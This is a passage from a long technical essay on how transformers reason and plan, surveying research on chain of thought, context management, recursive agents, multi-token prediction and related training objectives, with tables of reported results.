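Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, treat the number of written steps as a resource, like time or memory. Their main result is

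$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

where n is the length of the input and t(n) is the number of tokens the model writes before its answer. The left side means that t written tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The right side means that the transformer can't solve anything that would require much more than t units of memory. The table shows what follows for different lengths of reasoning.

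| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine, which has a fixed amount of memory, can track the order of five cups while somebody swaps them two at a time. A transformer that answers immediately can't do this for arbitrarily many swaps, assuming the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but one that writes down the new order after each swap can. Checking whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way connections takes about n² written tokens for an input of length n. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which log n tokens would help. That is only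 about ten tokens for an input of a thousand, so a brief remark before the answer may add almost nothing.

The limits apply to transformers whose numbers have about log n bits of precision. The proofs of what transformers can do also assume that each attention head divides its weight equally among the positions it selects, that no position attends to itself, and that each layer can normalise part of a hidden state separately. Real models don't quite meet these assumptions, but later results remove some of them. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2024) proved the first limits for multi-layer models of this type that don't depend on an unproved conjecture. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues showing that written steps also help with inherently serial problems when precision is finite.

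These theorems all concern whether suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. For example, a circuit of fixed depth can determine whether a digit occurs an even number of times by counting all the digits at once, but the models in the Tele-Lens study were close to chance on such questions without written reasoning. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit. For any given length, a deep enough network could do the work in one pass, as habryka supposed.

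### What ordinary text doesn't teach

In the dialogue with dxu, habryka accepted that a model can reason about distant goals in a chain of thought, but doubted that pretraining teaches it to do this well, partly because published text leaves out so much of the thinking behind it.

In experiments by Feng and colleagues, transformers trained to give the answer directly mostly scored below 60%, while those trained on enough worked solutions learned to solve the same problems step by step. This is good evidence that models can learn to write out intermediate steps when their training examples include every one. But habryka thinks ordinary text leaves those steps out, so the experiments are weak evidence that a model would learn to write them from books and web pages.

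dxu imagined training data without this gap. Suppose someone narrates their thoughts while solving a competition problem, and the narration is many times longer than the context window. Could a model follow along and keep producing useful continuations? dxu doubted that GPT-4 could on very hard problems, and had not been impressed by ChatGPT in similar trials. But dxu thought it was possible in principle as long as every window-length stretch made clear which problem the person was solving, and expected larger models to do better. habryka also expected that a model could follow along, but only "kind of by accident", as a by-product of predicting each token.

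### A task that doesn't fit

Suppose a model has a context window of 8,000 tokens. A user gives it 20 reports of 2,000 tokens each and asks which supplier made the most late deliveries, not counting delays caused by strikes. The question takes 200 tokens, and the model writes 400 tokens of notes after each report.

If the model just reads on, the question drops out of its window 800 tokens into the fourth report. The window still contains the model's recent notes, and it will probably continue them in the same style, but nothing in the window states what the notes are for. If the third report had no strikes, for example, the model may start counting strike delays in the fourth.

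Restating the question before each report solves this problem by reminding the model what to count. But by the time the model starts the fifth report, its notes on the first are gone, so it has lost some of the counts.

Now suppose the model also carries forward a running total for each supplier, which takes another 100 tokens. Before each report, it then has 300 tokens containing everything it needs from the past. The report and its notes bring that to 2,700 tokens, whether there are 20 reports or 2,000. The extra text is about 11% of the total.

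This works because the answer needs only a few totals from the earlier reports. If report 18 mentions that two suppliers are the same company, the model can add their totals. But if it mentions that a certain port was on strike in March, the model may have to reread all the earlier reports, because it didn't keep the dates. A summary's usefulness depends on how well the model predicts what will matter later, so writing one takes some planning.

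### One wrong step in a hundred

Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and even a 1% error rate leaves only about a 13% chance of 200 correct tokens in a row. In Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the same calculation leads to a more hopeful point. If every step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with an overall success rate of s is about

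$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate. At 99.9% accuracy it can complete about 693 steps, and at 99.99% about 6,930. A gain of less than one percentage point in single-step accuracy can therefore make the task it can complete ten times as long.

The formula assumes that the chance of an error stays the same throughout and that the model never corrects one. Checking breaks the second assumption. Suppose the model reviews each step, never rejects a correct one, notices 90% of its errors and then tries again. The chance that an accepted step is wrong falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of 200 correct steps rises from 13% to 82%. The model has to redo fewer than one step in a hundred. A real model's checks won't be this good, because it may well overlook an error for the same reason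 that it made it. (Many "errors" in prose don't matter either, since a different word may do just as well.)

Sinha and colleagues tested how accuracy changes during a long task by giving models a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its value to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

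Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with answers containing a chosen share of errors. More errors made the model less accurate at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too got worse when some were wrong. This fairly directly supports habryka's worry that a model that goes off course will keep doing so. A model trained to continue a text in the most likely way may well follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

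The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models less to continue the text and more to get the answer right, or the models may do better because the thinking from earlier turns is no longer in the context. Removing earlier turns from the context also helped models that don't think first, which is some evidence for the second explanation. Asking a model to check its answers didn't fully solve the problem.

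Writing out their reasoning also let models do far more additions in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, couldn't reliably add more than six values. With it, DeepSeek-R1 could do over 100 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, with at least 80% accuracy. These were the leading models of 2025, so the figures are now useful mainly for showing how much writing first helped compared with answering directly. Adding a list of numbers is easier than most long tasks, because the order of the steps doesn't matter and no decision affects a later one.

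### Does reasoning work beyond its training length?

dxu thought it unlikely that reasoning would stop working beyond its training length, mainly because AlphaZero plays better with longer searches than those it learned from. In a search, the program asks the network to evaluate one position at a time and assembles the results in a tree. Searching 80,000 positions instead of 800 means asking the same kind of question 100 times as often. Each question is still about a single chessboard, much like those in training.

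A chain of thought differs from AlphaZero's search because every new token makes the text longer, and the network has to find the relevant parts of that longer text. After 10,000 tokens, a model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens has an input unlike any it saw in training. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that a network's judgements can combine into longer reasoning when each judgement is of a familiar kind, but not that a model can handle an ever longer text.

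Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, tested almost exactly this difference. They trained six-layer transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Here the model first has to open a subproblem for double(2), which returns 4. The square of 4 is 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One version had the whole calculation so far in its context, as in an ordinary chain of thought. The other had only the current subproblem, and passed only its answer back to the larger problem. Both learned from the same calculations, none longer than about 595 tokens.

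| Length compared with the training limit | Whole calculation visible | Only the subproblem visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The answers are single digits, so a score of about 10% is no better than guessing. The model with the ordinary chain of thought had therefore learned the kind of reasoning that dxu considered so unlikely. The other version began to fail only on the longest problems, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

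Yang and colleagues prove that an ordinary transformer can work out which subproblem is current and ignore everything else, with only a few more layers and a constant factor more parameters, so this wasn't a limit on what the network could represent. The network instead learned a simpler method that worked just as well on the training data. For example, an inner result may happen to match the final answer throughout the training range, so the model can copy it instead of doing the calculation. The paper's simplest illustration is a program that has to recognise strings of 0s followed by an equal number of 1s. If it only sees strings of up to four characters, it can memorise 01 and 0011 and never learn to count.

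Not every chain of thought fails soon after its training length. Feng and colleagues report that their models generalised well to longer inputs, and a large model's training text contains calculations of many lengths, which should make such shortcuts less useful. Yang and colleagues also gave both versions calculations that someone had already divided up correctly, whereas a model working on a real problem has to choose the divisions itself.

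### Opening a subtask and returning only the result

Several systems now let language models move between plan and detail in writing. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent (a model that can use tools over many steps) with two commands. With "branch", the agent writes instructions for a subtask and starts it. With "return", it writes a short report of the outcome, and the program removes the intermediate steps from its context. For instance, an agent looking for a musician can open a branch, read a dozen web pages about album releases and keep only the sentence that names the likely candidate. The main thread then consists mostly of the plan and a list of results.

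This approach is close to dxu's picture of moving up and down the ladder of abstraction, but it allows only two levels because an agent can't open a branch within a branch. A branch also has access to the main thread, so it lacks the strict separation that kept Yang and colleagues' model from taking shortcuts.

Sun and colleagues compared folding with keeping everything in the context and with writing a summary whenever the context is full. All the agents used the same 36-billion-parameter model. They tested the agents on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage solved before and after reinforcement learning.

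| Method and context limit | Research, before | Research, after | Software, before | Software, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, 32,000 tokens | 28.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| Keep everything, 327,000 tokens | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Summarise when full, 32,000 tokens | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Fold, 32,000 tokens | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| Fold with extra training signals, 32,000 tokens | 42.0 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

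Before training, folding did worse than a context ten times as large. The model had the commands but didn't use them very well. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only success, the two were about equal. But agents still often did long searches in the main thread, or finished a subtask and started the next one without returning to the main thread. Sun and colleagues then added penalties for these habits, and the last row shows the result.

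The lead of 62.0 over 54.0 could partly be luck, since there were only 150 research questions, and the 0.6-point difference on software is far too small to be meaningful. The reduction in context use is more convincing than the gains in accuracy. Trained summarising also came within a few points of the long context, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning to condense the past in some form. Folding has the advantage of condensing when a subtask ends, whereas summarising when the context is full can interrupt the model partway through one.

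In *Recursive Language Models* by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), a program stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session, and the model sees only the text's length, a short extract and instructions for getting at the rest. The model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, passes each piece to a fresh copy of a language model and stores the answers. The copies can do the same with their pieces if the program allows more than one level. For the 20 delivery reports, the model could write a loop that asks a fresh copy about each report and then add up the counts with ordinary code.

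The gains were largest on a test where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries in a list. The input was only 32,000 tokens long, which GPT-5 can easily read in full, but it scored 0.1 out of 100. With one level of copies it scored 58.0, and with three levels 76.0. Summarising didn't help at all, presumably because no entry was safe to forget. (GPT-5 had a weaker model writing its summaries in this comparison, to save money.)

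On questions about a thousand documents (6 to 11 million tokens), the method with one level of copies answered 91.3% correctly, compared with 70.5% for summarising. But an existing coding agent that kept the documents in a file got 94.0% without this kind of recursion. For finding a few facts in a large collection, keeping the text outside the context seems to matter most. Dividing the reasoning matters more when the answer depends on the whole collection. But allowing more levels lowered the score of Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, on some tasks, because it often made syntax errors and each extra level gave it more chances to make them.

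### Knowing where to divide

Like people, models that divide a large goal need to know where to divide it. Zhang and colleagues tested the recursive method on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other, with and without hints on how to split the problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

| GPT-5.2 | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
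|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the model had to decide for itself how to split the problems. It did better overall than with ordinary reasoning, but far worse in mathematics and computer science. With hints, it solved slightly more problems in those two subjects than with ordinary reasoning. The huge improvements in logic and chess may be partly due to the model's ability to run code, which is a good way to follow the rules of a game exactly. But the hints added no new tools, so the difference between the last two rows is good evidence that choosing the subproblems was a large part of the difficulty.

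Models can improve at this with little training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of a larger model using the recursive method, and its scores on four unrelated tests rose by a median of 28%. That is close to the amount of training habryka guessed it would take to teach a model to restate its problem, but this model learned a different skill, and did so by imitating a stronger model. Sun and colleagues used 680 research questions and 740 software problems, though their agent made several attempts at each.

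In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce passages in texts of 64,000 tokens. The improvement carried over to texts of a million tokens with four times as many passages to find. Each copy of the model still reads only a short piece, so handling a longer text is much like giving AlphaZero a longer search. This experiment supports dxu's expectation about composition better than any result from a single long chain of thought, at least for tasks that divide into similar pieces.

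### Memory without much control

A model also has to notice when its current approach has stopped working. Psychologists count this ability among the executive functions, which people use to direct their own thinking. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave standard tests of executive function to six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

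In memory tests, the models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage seven. The models found it harder to repeat digits backwards, with accuracy ranging from 0 to 83% on 15 digits, but people usually fail after about five. Most models also did better than people on tests that combine remembering with another task, such as checking a sum.

The models did much worse on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. In this test, a person sorts cards by number, colour or shape without knowing which rule applies, and learns only whether each choice was right. After 10 to 15 cards, the rule changes without warning. Healthy adults get about 77% right. The models got between 12% and 32%, which is no better than picking one of the three rules at random each time. When the instructions described a good strategy, the best model reached about 50%.

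The models rarely stuck to the old rule after it changed, although a model with a perfect memory and poor control might be expected to. At most 10% of their answers followed the previous rule, slightly less than the 12% for people. The models mostly failed to settle on any rule, so their low scores provide little evidence about whether they could give up a plan that had stopped working.

Another test required the models to respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore the letters around it. When the other letters called for a different response, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, compared with over 90% for people. On this test, written reasoning raised one Llama model's accuracy from 47% to 91% and a Qwen model's from 64% to 98.5%, but it took hundreds or thousands of tokens to make a decision that takes a person half a second.

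Reasoning helped much less with the cards. Qwen3 8B got about half of them right with the best instructions, and a reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B did no better than the original. Some chains of thought didn't finish within 30,000 tokens, and others included made-up cards. Qwen3 8B sometimes abandoned a rule right after being told it was correct, reasoning that the rule might have changed. These are small and medium-sized models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may score much higher. But the pattern fits the results on folding and recursion, where models also improved greatly when they were taught when to start a subtask, how to divide it and when to stop.

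## Does predicting several tokens at once teach foresight?

Developers can also build foresight into pretraining by making a model predict more than the next token. The most widely used method is multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several future tokens from one position. It improves programming skill in large models and speeds up generation, but it doesn't train a model to choose a word for its effect on later text. Models trained this way have solved only the easier path-star graphs, while models trained with some less common methods have solved harder ones.

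### One hidden state, several guesses

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, split a model into a shared trunk and several output heads. The trunk reads the text and produces a hidden state at each position, as usual. Each head then uses that hidden state to predict a token at a different distance. After "So long and thanks", for example, the first head should predict "for", the second "all", the third "the" and the fourth "fish". Training adds up the penalties of all the heads at all positions:

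$$\mathcal{L}_n = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(x_{t+i} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

With n = 1, this is the ordinary loss. After training, one can discard the extra heads and generate text with the first head alone.

In ordinary training, a model predicts "all" with the true "for" already in its input. The second head has to predict "all" without "for", so the hidden state at "thanks" must contain information about words further on. The second head's error also reaches this hidden state directly. Pre-caching depends on a weaker signal, which arises only if a later position uses the hidden state to improve its prediction.

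Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the method works because it gives more weight to word choices that affect later text. Suppose a passage is easy to predict except for one word, which determines the next few. With four heads, the difficulty of that one choice appears in ten terms of the loss, because several heads at several positions have to predict the word or its consequences using only the text before it. An easy word appears in only four terms, and ordinary training counts each word once.

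Training with extra heads still doesn't reward steering. In the earlier example, word A begins 60% of continuations and has ten equally likely followers, while word B begins 40% and has only one. Before either word appears, the second head minimizes its average loss by giving B's follower a probability of 40% and each of A's followers 6%. That loss is 2.05 nats whatever the first head predicts, so the first head still minimizes its own loss by giving A exactly 60%, as in ordinary training.

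The example also shows that each head predicts one future token, averaged over everything that could come before it, so the heads don't form a joint plan. The most likely first word is A, and the most likely second word is the word that follows B, but no document contains that pair.

### Is this what habryka meant?

In the comments on his dialogue with dxu, habryka pointed to a paper that trains models on the next four tokens, apparently the one by Gloeckle and colleagues, and said it basically did what he had been talking about. Another commenter disagreed, saying that the paper adds a training task that helps the model learn more or faster but doesn't change how anyone uses the model. habryka, who hadn't read the paper in detail, replied that getting feedback from future tokens into the next-token objective was exactly what he had meant.

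The commenter was right that this isn't a two-token reasoner as habryka defined it, because the model generates no text during training and no head takes another head's output as input.

habryka's later and looser description does fit, since errors on future tokens train the present hidden state. But they already do that in ordinary training, through attention, and the extra heads only strengthen the effect. The results of multi-token prediction therefore can't confirm or refute his forecast that joint optimisation over many tokens would lead to quite different cognition.

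### Better code, mixed results on prose

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on at least 91 billion tokens of code. They removed one layer from the trunk for every head they added, so the multi-token and next-token models had the same number of parameters and took about the same computation to train. Multi-token prediction hurt the smallest models and helped the larger ones. The 13-billion-parameter multi-token model solved 12% more problems than its next-token counterpart on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks.

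The best number of tokens to predict was small. The table shows the percentage of problems that 7-billion-parameter models solved on the first attempt after training on 200 billion tokens. APPS is a third set of programming problems, and the table includes only its introductory ones.

| Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
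| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |

Predicting four tokens worked best on MBPP and HumanEval but worst on APPS, where all the scores are very low. The advantage also got smaller with more training. After four passes through the data, a total of one trillion tokens, the four-token model scored 2.4 points higher than the next-token model on MBPP, matched it on HumanEval and scored about a point lower on APPS.

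The gain was largest for models that read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Predicting eight bytes instead of one raised the MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%, while predicting 32 gave only 23.0%. A token in this data averages about 2.7 bytes, so eight bytes are about three tokens. Both experiments suggest that the useful distance is three or four tokens, which is about enough to finish an expression in a line of code but not to plan a program.

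Models trained on ordinary prose benefited less. On six standard tests, most of them multiple-choice, predicting two tokens didn't change scores and predicting four lowered them slightly. Both versions wrote better summaries than the next-token model after fine-tuning, but their lead shrank with more training data. On school mathematics problems, the two-token model beat the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but fell behind it after 500 billion, when the four-token model was also consistently worse. A method that taught general foresight should have helped with these problems, because they require several steps of reasoning.

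Two experiments on small models suggest that predicting several tokens at once makes useful operations easier to learn. In the first, Gloeckle and colleagues put made-up two-token names into children's stories and tested whether a model could complete a name that had already occurred. Training to predict two tokens greatly helped models with up to 30 million parameters, but the advantage had disappeared by 100 million. They think that the extra loss helps a model learn to carry information from one position to another, and that the next-token loss is enough once it has. In the second experiment, on polynomial arithmetic, multi-token prediction improved accuracy more than a threefold increase in model size did.

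### Faster generation or better planning?

The extra heads can also speed up generation. They guess the next few tokens, the model checks all the guesses in a single forward pass, and the program keeps those that match what the model would have written. For the 7-billion-parameter model, an average of 2.5 out of 3 guesses on code were right, and generation was 3 times as fast on code and 2.7 times as fast on prose. The speed-up works because many tokens, such as the rest of a long name, are easy to guess in advance. It doesn't depend on better planning, since the text stays the same.

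Developers of large models have since adopted multi-token prediction. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) names DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, and Ling-V2. DeepSeek's version predicts future tokens one after another instead of in parallel, and only a short distance ahead. The paper gives its purpose as faster generation, so a company's use of the method is weak evidence that it improves planning.

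Ordinary models can also make such guesses with little or no extra training. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) observes that they already contain a lot of information about later tokens and fine-tunes a model to use it, with light additions that leave its next-token predictions as good as before. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) doesn't train the model. It adds placeholder tokens to the input and reads the guesses from them, which made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model about 1.5 to 1.65 times as fast. Much of the models' information about later tokens is presumably the breadcrumbs that Rofin and colleagues found.

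The argument that multi-token prediction teaches planning comes mainly from tasks with a clear structure. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) trains models to predict several tokens at once but has them generate one at a time, so any gain must come from what they learned in training. It argues that predicting further ahead helps a model learn which places in a network can be reached from which others. If a route goes from A through B to C, the output head that predicts two tokens ahead learns at A that C is two steps away, while an ordinary model learns only the steps from A to B and from B to C. *Enhancing Visual Planning with Auxiliary Tasks and Multi-token Prediction* (2025) uses the same kind of training for planning from visual input, where training data are scarce and actions follow one another in regular ways.

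*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts that predicting several tokens at once improves planning on graphs, but warns that a model may behave better without having learned the rules of its environment. For instance, a model that has learned that C is two steps from A may jump straight from A to C without checking that B, the step between them, is still open.

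The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) adds that some documents and plans will be longer than any fixed number of predicted tokens. Predicting more tokens at once doesn't help much, because the exact word a hundred tokens ahead is nearly unpredictable in most prose, and a head trained to predict it would mostly learn which words are common.

### Hiding the answer or turning it round

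For path-star graphs, Bachmann and Nagarajan tried a more radical version called teacherless training. The model reads the graph and the question, followed by identical dummy tokens in place of the true answer, and must predict the whole answer, such as 4 8 2 7. Since it never sees the 8 as part of the answer, it can't use the Clever Hans cheat. After training, it also reads dummy tokens, so it produces the path without reading its own output.

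The other remedy keeps ordinary training but reverses the answer, which becomes 7 2 8 4. Only one edge leads to each node, so every step is now a simple lookup. The table shows the percentage of correct paths with each method.

| Graph | GPT-Mini, teacherless | GPT-2 large, teacherless | GPT-Mini, reversed | GPT-2 large, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of length 5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
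| 2 paths of length 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of length 5 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of length 5 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of length 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Teacherless training either worked almost perfectly or failed completely. In most of the failures, the model couldn't fit its training data, probably because it had no easy method to start with. Mamba failed on every graph with teacherless training but did well with reversed answers on all but the widest graph.

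When teacherless training works, it teaches a model to look ahead. On graphs with five paths, GPT-2 large learned to predict the later nodes before it learned to predict the earlier ones, as you would expect if it worked backward from the goal. To output node 8 correctly, it must already have found node 2 and stored it in its hidden states. Reversing the path gets better scores because it removes the need for foresight, but someone has to know in advance which order is easy.

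In the experiment on three-digit sums, reversal, which starts with the last digit as a person adding on paper does, needed slightly fewer examples than teacherless training. Neither method is easy to apply to a novel, because most words on a page are unpredictable without the preceding words, and writing a story backwards doesn't make it easier to plan.

### Putting the future into the text

*Looking beyond the next token* changes the training text instead of the model. Its method, Trelawney, copies a piece of later text to an earlier point and places it between two special markers. On the example graph, the answer 4 8 2 7 would become 4, then the marked piece "2", then 8 2 7. The model trains on this text with the ordinary next-token loss, but it isn't penalised for failing to predict the opening marker. Half of the training examples stay unchanged.

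When the model predicts the marked 2, it hasn't seen the 8, so it has to trace one step back from the goal. Predicting the 8 then takes one more step back. In the unchanged examples, the model must take both steps at once. So Trelawney provides the shorter tasks that Frydenlund considers missing from ordinary training on this puzzle.

The table compares the percentage of correct paths after Trelawney and after ordinary training. Both used a pretrained Llama model with one billion parameters and 200,000 examples. Here the marked piece was a random stretch of the path that never included the first node after the start.

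| Training and generation | 2 paths of length 5 | 5 paths of length 5 | 20 paths of length 5 | 2 paths of length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| Trelawney, ordinary generation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Trelawney, model first writes a marked piece | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 |

The model could find the path on the shorter graphs without writing a subgoal first, so it had learned to look ahead silently, but it had to write the subgoal on the longer ones. A model with three billion parameters could solve even the longer graphs without writing a subgoal. With ordinary training, this larger model also solved the graphs with two and five paths of length 5, which is further evidence that the original failure isn't absolute.

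Trelawney also helped on a more complicated task, in which the model carries out an algorithm to find groups of nodes that can all reach one another. On the largest graphs, it raised accuracy from 27% to 48% with ordinary generation and to 51% when the model wrote a future step first.

In another experiment, GPT-4 judged children's stories written by the models. When the researchers specified a later sentence as a goal, GPT-4 preferred the Trelawney stories 77% of the time over those from an ordinary model that got its goal through examples in the prompt. Without a goal, the figure was 40%, clearly below half. The researchers attribute this to the endings and see no loss of coherence or creativity. The method seems better at steering a story to a given goal than at teaching a model to choose a good goal.

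### Reading from both ends

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, train two networks together. One reads the beginning of a text from left to right and summarises it in a hidden state, F. The other reads an ending from right to left and summarises it in B. From F and B, the model predicts the token after the beginning and the token before the ending, and its loss is

$$-\log p(x_{t+1}\mid F,B)\;-\;\log p(x_{t+k-1}\mid F,B)$$

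if the beginning stops at position t and the ending starts at position t + k. Training uses every possible pair of a beginning and an ending, almost 33,000 pairs for a text of 256 tokens.

Only the first network reads the graph. Suppose the beginning stops at 4 and the ending is "2 7". The model then has to predict 8, the node just before 2. It can't go back to the list of edges, because the prediction uses only F and B. F must therefore already contain the 8, and to handle other endings, it must also contain the 2 and the 7. Once F holds the whole path, choosing the first node is easy. When the model is in use, it gets an empty ending and writes from left to right, so it no longer needs to run the second network.

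Hu and colleagues compared this model with several others that had the same data and at least as much computation. It solved all three kinds of graph they tried: two paths of length 5, five paths of length 5, and two paths of length 20. The model with ordinary training only guessed, and the one with teacherless training solved only the first kind. Training on questions about nodes partway along the path also failed, though Frydenlund later had a few successes with it. The new model could only guess when Hu and colleagues removed either the second network or the prediction of the previous token.

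They also prove that a perfectly trained model of this kind stores a belief state in F, meaning all the information from the past that helps predict the future. Multi-token prediction doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the next two digits are always 00 or 11 after one beginning and 01 or 10 after another, with equal probability in each case. After either beginning, each head correctly gives 0 and 1 equal probability. The hidden state entering the heads can therefore fail to record which beginning occurred, even though the beginning and the first digit together determine the second.

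The evidence for the Belief State Transformer comes from small models. The second network and the many pairs increase the compute needed for training, and Hu and colleagues leave open how well the method works at larger scale.

### Predicting the next hidden state

Some of the same researchers later proposed a way to get belief states with less compute. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary next-token training and adds a small network that predicts the model's next hidden state from its current one and the true next token. Training penalises the difference between the predicted and actual hidden states, but treats the actual one as fixed, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by making all its hidden states alike.

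The repeating source of a 0, a 1 and a random digit shows why this helps. An ordinary model could use the same final hidden state after 01 and after 10, since its next prediction is the same in both cases. But if a 0 comes next, the digit after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The small network would have to predict two different hidden states from identical inputs, which is impossible. To reduce the penalty, the model has to represent the two beginnings differently.

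Teoh and colleagues prove that perfect training of this kind produces belief states, even if the small network only ever predicts one step ahead. They report that it gives better accuracy than next-token training on tests of reasoning, planning and language, and makes generation up to 3.3 times as fast. The added network is small and needed only during training, so it should add little computation. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) has since used the one-step version. The method trains a model to keep the information it needs to predict the future, but choosing a future worth aiming for is a separate problem.

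Other methods predict a rough description of the future instead of exact words. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists several of them. One uses a single extra head to predict the order in which tokens will appear, and another predicts concepts that each cover several tokens. In future-summary prediction, the target is either the unordered set of words in a later stretch of text or a summary learned by a second model that processes the text backwards. A rough description avoids the difficulty of predicting distant words exactly. Halfway through a detective story, a reader can't predict the hundredth word from now, but "glove", "trial" and "verdict" may well be among the next thousand. According to the paper, such methods learn more from the same amount of text, which is a different benefit from better planning.

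### When no order is easy

Reversing an answer helps only if one of the possible orders is easy. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces open-ended tasks designed to address this limitation. One is modelled on the joke that spies wear sneakers, in which "sneakers" connects two otherwise unrelated ideas, spies and shoes. The model learns from triplets of two "siblings" followed by their "parent" and must then produce new triplets. It should choose the parent first, although the parent comes last, so writing the parent first would make the task easy. In a second task, the model must name three nodes that are all connected to each other. Each node depends on the other two, so no order makes this task easy.

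The score is the share of a model's outputs that are valid, not copied from the training data and different from each other. Teacherless fine-tuning gave Gemma, a Google model with two billion parameters, a higher score than next-token fine-tuning on all four tasks, and reduced copying. Next-token training didn't fail here as it did on the path-star graphs, but the model learned less from the same data. The difference appeared even when the task required looking only two tokens ahead.

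Diffusion language models also did better than next-token models on these tasks. A common type of diffusion model learns to predict hidden tokens in a text from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds, so it can choose the end of a sentence before the middle. On a path-star graph, random hiding would sometimes leave the 2 visible while the model predicts the 8, and sometimes hide both, so the model would train on both easy and hard versions of the search. But diffusion models also differ from ordinary ones in how they read and generate text, so we can't attribute their better scores to the training objective alone. These tasks also reward variety, and a model that produces many valid triplets might still fail a puzzle with only one solution.

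## What changes when training rewards the outcome of a whole answer?

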